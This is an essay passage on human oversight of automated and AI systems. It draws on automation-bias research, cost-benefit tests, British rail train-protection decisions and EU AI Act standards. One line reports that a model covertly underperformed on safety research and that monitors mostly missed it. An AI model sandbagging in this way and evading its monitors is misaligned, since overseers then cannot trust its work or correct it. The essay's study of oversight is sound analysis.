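Volvo, which built the car, had also fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians without a human watching, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give priority to one set of commands over the other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo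 had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit may be smaller. But it would have to be much smaller before the manual controls seemed the better safeguard.

After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. By December 2018, nine months later, its test cars were back on the road with Volvo's braking switched on. Most of the cost was presumably engineering time, which Uber paid for only once, unlike a second operator's wages.

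People can also be watching a system and still fail to stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, partly because Boeing had told them too little about it and trained them poorly, and two aircraft crashed. At Polish job centres, advisers could officially override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories of support, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Checking only that an override existed would not have revealed the problems in either case.

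### Approval without scrutiny

Reviewers who have time and a working override may still accept whatever the system proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more damage when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. Adding an explanation to an AI agent's requests might therefore make reviewers less careful.

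In these experiments, the reviewers wanted to avoid the mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied decisions in which the reviewers' interests could differ from the applicants'. They ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Such a reviewer might catch many loans that would lose the bank money but very few unfair refusals, so a single catch rate for both would be meaningless.

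Managers can produce the same result with targets. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, and staff were formally responsible for checking them. Many staff sent the notices out without proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

Reviewers can miss what they are looking for. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a model's covert underperformance on safety research.

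Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list the likely causes of automation bias, including tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, screen design and whether the reviewer is accountable for the outcome. The company using the system controls most of these, yet the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of the bias falls on the builder. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that builders will treat this as a duty to print a warning, and argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias in practice.

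Research on bias in court decisions suggests some measures that might improve review, such as slowing the pace of decisions and simplifying each one. Reviewers can also overcorrect and reject good recommendations along with bad ones, so making them more suspicious does not necessarily prevent more harm.

### If overseers catch little

This evidence creates a problem for any test that weighs cost against benefit. If reviewers catch few mistakes, they provide little benefit, so a company can more easily justify having no reviewers. A company could even gain by giving reviewers a confusing screen, because their poor results would help it justify dismissing them.

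The company must count improvements to the reviewers' work among its options. An AI agent's payment mistakes would cost clients £400,000 a year if nobody checked them, and a reviewer costs £60,000 a year. With the confusing screen, the reviewer catches 4% of the mistakes, which prevents £16,000 of harm. Even a disproportion factor of 3 would justify spending only £48,000 to prevent that much harm. If a better screen and a lighter workload cost another £20,000 a year and raise the catch rate to 40%, the company pays £80,000 to prevent £160,000 of harm. It must then pay for both the reviewer and the improvements, even if it weighs cost and benefit equally.

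Sometimes no affordable improvement works, perhaps because the agent's mistakes look just like its correct payments. The reply then is that the duty concerns the risk, and the risk is still there. Useless reviewers make other safeguards more valuable, because those safeguards now have more harm to prevent. Restricting the agent to payees whom clients have already approved would prevent 70% of whatever harm the reviewer misses, but cost the company £450,000 a year in lost business. At a disproportion factor of 3, the results are:

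| Mistakes the reviewer can catch | Is the reviewer required? | Is the restriction required? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes, because £60,000 is below the limit of £600,000 | No, because £450,000 is above the limit of £420,000 |
| 4% | No, because £60,000 is above the limit of £48,000 | Yes, because £450,000 is below the limit of £840,000 |

The company with ineffective reviewers saves £60,000 in wages but has to spend £450,000 on the restriction. It would be much better off making its reviewers effective, and the law should create that incentive.

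The reply only works if the company uses the same catch rate for both decisions. It has an incentive to say that reviewers catch almost nothing when it wants to avoid paying them, and that they catch half when it wants to avoid restricting the agent. Overstating the catch rate is probably more common, because companies can point to a reviewer they already employ. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch the errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments that busy doctors could not always challenge.

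The reply also depends on the disproportion factor. If the company weighed cost and benefit evenly, it would not have to adopt the restriction, which costs £450,000 and prevents at most £280,000 of harm. With reviewers who catch 4%, it would need neither safeguard, and clients would lose £400,000 a year. Supporters of even weighing would accept that result, because each safeguard costs more than it saves.

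Slower operation can substitute for oversight only if it limits harm without anyone's help. Capping how much money the agent can send in a day does this, but holding each payment for longer does nothing if the reviewers cannot recognise a bad one. After the crash in Tempe, Uber cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduces the energy of an impact by more than two-thirds whether or not anybody is watching. It also confined its tests to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

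The company choosing these substitutes may not be the one best able to provide them. A business that rents an AI agent can restrict what it does, but usually cannot correct the mistakes built into it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to businesses that deploy their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

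### Measuring what overseers catch

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking oversight. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether there is a stop button and whether the overseers have been trained. This is cheap, but the Polish job centres might have passed. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record how many faulty outputs the overseers detect, whether they intervene when they should and whether their corrections are right. Such studies take money and expertise, and their results may not hold in other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest using them where a checklist leaves the answer unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the "best possible" one.

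For the payments agent, the direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant false payments among the real ones and block the false ones from going out. They should be about as rare as real mistakes, because people who expect frequent mistakes look harder. If 1 payment in 1,000 is bad, reviewers must check 60,000 payments to see 60 planted ones. At two minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person or five weeks for a team of ten. The reviewers would be checking payments anyway, so the test adds little to wages.

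Sixty planted mistakes give only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch 45, the true rate probably lies between 63% and 84%. That range is narrow enough to tell a useful reviewer from a useless one, but not to decide a close case. The company should also record how many good payments the reviewers block, since a reviewer who rejected every payment would catch every mistake.

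Planting mistakes is harder where nobody agrees on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision cannot prove automation bias, and that the correct outcome may be hard or impossible to identify. In recruitment, a tester could plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnic background and see whether reviewers correct the system when it scores them differently.

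To measure the benefit of a longer delay, the company could randomly hold some payments for ten minutes and others for an hour, then compare how many planted mistakes the reviewers catch. It should report the full range of response times, not just the average, and include reviewers who never responded. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues ask driving researchers to publish the time for each takeover.

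The company should test the effect of extra staff in a similar way, by having two reviewers separately check the same planted mistakes and counting how often both miss the same one. To test a stop control, it could hold unannounced drills, including at night, and time how long the people on duty take to notice the fault, decide to stop the system and bring it to a safe halt. Uber had the equivalent figures for one operator in its records but had not looked at them before the crash.

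## Who decides what is proportionate

A company that has measured how many mistakes its reviewers catch must still decide whether catching more is worth the added burden, and its decision is rarely final. Suppose a designer sells an AI agent that adjusts the chemicals at a water treatment works. The designer must choose how long the agent waits before making each change, to give the operator on duty time to check it. Over the agent's life, up to five bodies may judge whether that wait is long enough.

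The designer judges first. It has seen the test results and knows what is lost by waiting another minute, so for some time it will understand the agent better than anyone else. It also wants to sell the agent, and managers may prefer a faster rival. If the designer sets the wait at two minutes, most buyers will probably leave it there.

A standards body, a committee that writes technical rules for all products of a kind, may also have a view on what is proportionate. Its members come largely from companies that make those products. They know what several manufacturers can build, but not how many people work the night shift at a particular site, and they benefit from rules that their own products already meet. They may take years to agree on a text, so their rules often describe the previous generation of products.

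A regulator can compare many sites, but it gets most of its figures from the companies. It may be too strict, because the public blames regulators for poisonings but seldom for preventing a cheaper water supply. It may also be too lenient if it has few inspectors. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, the head of HSE told the public inquiry that the railway inspectorate had lacked resources and placed too much trust in duty-holders. However, a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. An HSE inspector can order a company to stop an activity that risks serious injury, and the company can appeal to an employment tribunal.

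A court usually rules after an accident, and only if somebody sues or prosecutes. It has no stake in the agent's sales, and it can compel the designer to produce documents and answer questions about them, so it may learn more about this one decision than the regulator did. But it sees the one case in which a two-minute wait was too short, and none of the thousands in which a longer wait would have delayed a necessary dose. *Edwards v National Coal Board* requires the court to judge the designer on what it knew or should have known beforehand, which is hard to do when the court already knows that people were hurt.

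The legislature knows the least of the five about water treatment. It usually acts last, after a disaster has made the subject urgent, but its law then binds the designers of every later system. It is also the only one that can raise taxes to pay for a safeguard, and the only one that voters can remove.

### British Rail and automatic train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) calculates the highest safe speed from the signals and the track ahead, warns a driver who exceeds it, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. With ATP a machine supervises a human, rather than a human supervising an AI agent, but the owner still had to decide how much to spend on supervision. The people judging ATP also had better evidence than most people judging AI oversight, because an engineer can calculate whether a train will stop within 200 yards but not whether a tired reviewer will catch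 a mistake.

The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash, which had a different cause, recommended fitting ATP to a large part of the network within five years. British Rail, the state-owned operator, tested two versions and reported in 1994. It estimated that equipping the whole network would cost about £759 million net over 20 years, according to a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1996). British Rail and Railtrack, which took over the tracks in 1994, put this at £14 million for each death prevented, compared with the £4 million they considered good value.

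The Health and Safety Commission (HSC), which then set policy for HSE, later arrived at £11 million, or £5 million if the railway fitted ATP only at high-risk places. The last column of the table uses the value of preventing a death on the roads, £1.14 million at 2000 prices, which HSE later adopted for the railways too. Adjusting for inflation would make the multiples in that column slightly larger.

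| Estimate | Cost per death prevented | Multiple of £4 million | Multiple of £1.14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Rail and Railtrack, whole network | £14 million | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| HSC, whole network | £11 million | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| HSC, high-risk places only | £5 million | 1.3 | 4.4 |

If a life is valued at £4 million, a disproportion factor of 3 would excuse the railway from a national scheme on British Rail's cost estimate but not on HSC's, while a factor of 10 would require the scheme on both. At £1.14 million, a factor of 3 would excuse the railway on both estimates. The railway's £4 million may already include some extra weight for safety, in which case multiplying it by 10 would count that weight twice. The two cost estimates are fairly close, so the answer depends much more on the value of a life and the factor than on the price of the equipment.

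Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, announced the decision on 30 March 1995. According to Hansard (1995), British Rail and Railtrack had advised him that the costs of a national scheme far outweighed its benefits. HSC agreed and thought other investments would save more lives for the money. Accidents that ATP would prevent caused only about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. Mawhinney accepted HSC's advice in full, including its view that ATP might be justified on parts of the network and should be standard on new high-speed lines.

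Three bodies considered British Rail's report, and none closed a large gap in it. HSC and Railtrack both judged the report "thorough and sound". The worst accident it counted, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people. British Rail recognised that a similar accident could easily kill ten times as many, but left such disasters out of its calculations because it knew no ready way to quantify them (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004, *Evaluating train protection systems*).

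### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and seven people died in the crash. According to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*, the train had ATP on board, but it was not in use. The train's older warning system, which sounds an alarm as the driver approaches a red signal, was switched off because of a fault that the operator knew about and had not repaired. The national calculation could not justify either failure, because Great Western had already bought the equipment and faced only the much smaller cost of keeping it working and using it.

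On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, two miles outside Paddington station, and hit an express almost head-on. The crash killed 31 people. The driver had qualified 13 days earlier. Other drivers had passed the same signal when it was red eight times in the previous six years, and a working automatic train protection system would have stopped the train.

After an earlier incident in which a driver passed a red signal, Thames Trains commissioned a cost-benefit study for its routes, which found that ATP was not worth the money. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticised the company's driver training but called its 1998 decision not to fit ATP "reasonable", as Railway Gazette reported. He judged the company on what it could have known at the time, which follows the approach in Edwards.

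The cheaper measures had failed too. Railtrack should have assessed the risk at the signal after drivers repeatedly passed it at red, but it did not. ATP was rejected partly on the claim that other investments would save more lives, which is a good argument only if somebody makes those investments. If an AI company turns down a second reviewer because a better screen would catch more mistakes, it should be obliged to give its clients the better screen.

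### What the calculation left out

Riddington and colleagues, whose paper grew out of their work for a later inquiry, tried to include the disasters. They ran 1,000 simulations of 25 years of trains between Paddington and Didcot, a route that includes Ladbroke Grove. In each run, a computer randomly drew the number of accidents, then the severity of each one from a distribution based on 480 accidents. The three worst of those 480 account for about 29% of the total harm, so the estimate depends substantially on whether an analyst counts them.

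In the case they thought most likely, the benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in 48% of the runs, and they called the decision marginal. But the average gain across all the runs was £10.8 million, because the few runs with a disaster showed very large gains. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the average, so on these assumptions ATP was worth fitting to this line even without a disproportion factor.

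Other assumptions reverse the result. With a life valued at £1 million, a discount rate of 8% and fewer accidents, the average run lost £6.4 million. The 8% was the return British Rail had to earn on large investments. At that rate, preventing a death in 20 years counts about a fifth as much as preventing one today, compared with more than half as much at the 3% that Riddington and colleagues prefer. British Rail's engineers had no special knowledge of how much a future passenger's life should count, but the calculation required a figure, which came from a rule about investment returns.

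### The cheaper system

Ministers had signed the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 that summer, before the second crash. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the regulations required ATP where it was reasonably practicable, and otherwise a simpler system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), by the end of 2003. TPWS automatically brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but it does not monitor speed continuously.

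The industry told ministers that TPWS would remove over 80% of the risk that ATP would remove, while the inquiry expected it to reduce the likelihood of deaths by about two-thirds. With good enough brakes, TPWS could stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the usual 200 yards beyond the signal, but trains may exceed 75 mph on about a third of the network. Dyer reports that it would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall. Railtrack had expected TPWS to cost about a fifth as much as ATP, but by 2001 the estimate had passed £450 million, more than half of British Rail's 1994 figure for ATP.

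Buying the cheaper system first also weakened the case for the better one. Suppose ATP would prevent 30 deaths and TPWS would prevent 20 of those. Once TPWS is in place, ATP prevents only 10 more, so its cost per death prevented triples. According to Riddington and colleagues, a 2002 industry report estimated that quickly installing ATP's European successor would cost £75 million per life saved. Whoever chooses the first measure therefore largely decides whether the next will look proportionate.

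### The inquiry's view

Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff, who had investigated Southall, published the report of their joint inquiry into train protection in 2001. They accepted cost-benefit analysis as one factor in safety decisions but not as the only criterion. They found that any future ATP system would cost many times what such an analysis could support, yet there still seemed to be a general consensus in favour of it. They did not judge whether the systems passed the reasonable practicability test, and they considered it a matter for government whether to spend huge sums on ATP instead of on other rail or road safety schemes.

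They turned to government for a legal reason as well as a democratic one. Under the privatised railway's rules, Railtrack could impose a new safety requirement on the train companies only if it was reasonably practicable. In 1995 its safety director had told the chief railway inspector that Railtrack had no legal basis for providing ATP if it failed that test. A rule meant to set a company's minimum duty had come to limit what Railtrack could demand. The inquiry concluded that only regulation, backed by assured funding, would get the systems fitted. It asked for a legal deadline for fast trains, which Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* gives as 2008 and Dyer as 2010.

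The government did not keep to that timetable. Ministers accepted the argument in the industry's 2002 report that hurrying would push passengers onto the roads, where more of them would die. HSE meanwhile reduced the value it placed on a rail passenger's life. It had used £2.65 million when assessing TPWS, according to a written answer in Hansard (2002). After research into what people would pay to reduce their risks, and expert evidence at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, it stopped encouraging any figure above the £1.14 million used for roads. Riddington and colleagues thought one such estimate, presented by an economist on Railtrack's behalf, was unreliable because it contradicted most of the evidence from other studies. They also noted that its sample was only 150 people.

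### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

British Rail had to persuade a regulator and a minister. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a system that marks exams or ranks job applicants will do its own assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies and put it on the market without needing approval from an outside body. The Act requires oversight "commensurate" with the risk, and the provider is the first to judge what that means.

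Harmonised standards are supposed to guide that judgement. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. For human oversight the standard will be EN 18229-1, which also deals with record-keeping and transparency. It was still under development on 18 February 2026, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). VDE, a German engineering association that also sells advice on complying with the Act, expects the standard to cover how oversight fits into risk management, what the provider should build in, what the deployer should do, and what the instructions should tell the deployer about the overseers' competence.

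Those topics suggest a standard about methods. If the final text asks for a documented method but sets no times or caseloads, two providers of exam-marking software could both follow it while one gives teachers ten minutes to check each script and the other thirty seconds. The committee also affects when the law takes effect, since late standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

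National authorities can later overrule a provider by ordering it to correct, withdraw or recall a system. They may also demand further measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. But they first have to find out about the thirty seconds, and a provider that has followed the standard will have a good answer.

### Letting affected people take part

Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should have this much influence. Their members come mostly from the technology industry, have little experience of human rights, and do little to let anyone else take part. Leaving the decision to "good practice" would hand it to the largest companies. In 2023, for example, Google said it would "recalibrate" the amount of AI risk it accepted so that OpenAI did not overtake it.

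Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose that affected people should have a say in judgements about acceptable risk, and that regulators with political legitimacy should make those judgements or at least guide them. They cite research by Christine Galvagna of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found that civil society groups often lack the money to take part in writing standards, fail to meet the eligibility rules, or have little influence when they do take part. Galvagna recommends paying individuals to take part and funding a central hub to support them.

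The European Parliament wanted Article 9 itself to mention involving "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant. In the final Act, this appears only in the preamble, so a provider that consults nobody does not breach Article 9 for that reason alone. The Commission can still write its own specifications if the standards fall short, which would put a public body in charge of the details.

People affected by an AI system can correct its provider's view of the harm. Suppose software flags suspicious claims for housing benefit, and the agency plans to stop payment on each flagged claim until an officer has reviewed it. The designer may regard a ten-day stop as a minor drawback of careful oversight. Claimants could explain that ten days without rent money can start an eviction, and that they would much prefer payments to continue during the review. They would probably know less than the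 designer about how often the software is wrong. Those who attend a meeting may also differ from those who don't, and a company that chooses whom to invite can choose people who will agree with it. The planned powers for union officials in New South Wales to inspect AI systems would help with this, because officials would not need an invitation.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The developers of the most capable AI models set most of their own risk thresholds, but Anthropic and OpenAI now have outside evaluators working inside their companies. One is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. There are limits on what the evaluators can publish about their findings.

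Working inside a company helps an evaluator check the company's account of its own oversight. Suppose a developer announces that people review every risky action its model takes. An evaluator with access to the records might find that each review lasts eight seconds, which an outsider could not learn from the announcement. Some limits on publishing are reasonable, because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker or a rival. But if the evaluator may say only that the reviews are short, readers cannot judge whether longer ones would have been worth the cost.

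An evaluator such as METR that finds a problem also cannot make the company fix it. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining. If METR thought a developer's reviewers had too little time to check a new model's work, the developer could still release the model.

Few others could stop the release. A company's board can, but it owes duties to the company as well as the public. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU, and can fine a developer that refuses. Amodei's proposed law, with its 60 to 90 day wait, would also let the US government block risky training, which suggests that the government has no general power to do so now. Courts could act after an accident, but by then the people a delay might have protected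 would already have been harmed.

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to decide more of what is proportionate. In a September 2026 report, it found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none co-ordinates the others, and it called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It would also ban some of the most dangerous uses outright, so nobody would have to weigh the cost of overseeing them.

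### Experts or voters

People who favour expert discretion can argue that the money spent on train protection might have prevented more deaths elsewhere. British Rail estimated that £759 million would prevent about 54 deaths. If road schemes had been available at £1.14 million for each death prevented, the same sum would have prevented more than 600. Road deaths come one or two at a time and get little attention, so a legislature that follows the news may spend too much on trains. Experts can compare the two calmly and revise a figure without waiting for parliamentary time.

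However, a railway company that saves money on ATP does not spend it on roundabouts. Only a government can move the money, so the inquiry had good reason to leave the choice to government. Experts also have interests of their own, or clients who do. And the ATP estimates differed mainly because of their assumptions about the value of a life, how quickly that value should fall with time, and whether thirty deaths in one crash are worse than thirty in separate crashes. Technical training does not qualify anyone to settle these questions for other people.

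Public opinion was also unclear. Surveys of what people would pay for a little more safety helped persuade HSE that a rail death should count the same as a road death. The reaction to the Ladbroke Grove crash suggested that people wanted rail deaths to count for more. Both are evidence of public opinion, but survey respondents are thinking about their own small risks, while people reading about a crash are thinking about what a railway should be allowed to do.

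A regulator could test some of this by giving the same files on an AI system to several teams of experts, each paid by a different party, and asking how much harm a longer pause would prevent. If their answers were close, that would support leaving such estimates to experts. If each team's answer favored whoever was paying it, that would support taking the estimates away from company experts, though not necessarily giving them to politicians. The regulator could also show a panel of ordinary citizens the full figures, including what else the money could buy. If they still wanted to spend more on preventing disasters, the law should reflect that preference. If they changed their minds, the case for following expert calculations would be stronger.

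The evidence from the railways suggests that the legislature should set the weights and a regulator should check the estimates. Parliament would do part of this for nuclear sites if it passed the promised definition of gross disproportion. For AI, the law could fix the disproportion factor and the value of the relevant harms, and let the regulator update the required pauses and staffing as models change. The designer would still do the first calculation, because only the designer has the information in time.

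Both sides of this argument need to see the calculation. British Rail's report went into the House of Commons Library eight months before Mawhinney's decision, so a member of Parliament could have read that its calculation left out disasters. The designer of the water treatment agent has no general duty to publish the reasons for the agent's two-minute wait, and without them neither experts nor voters can check that choice.
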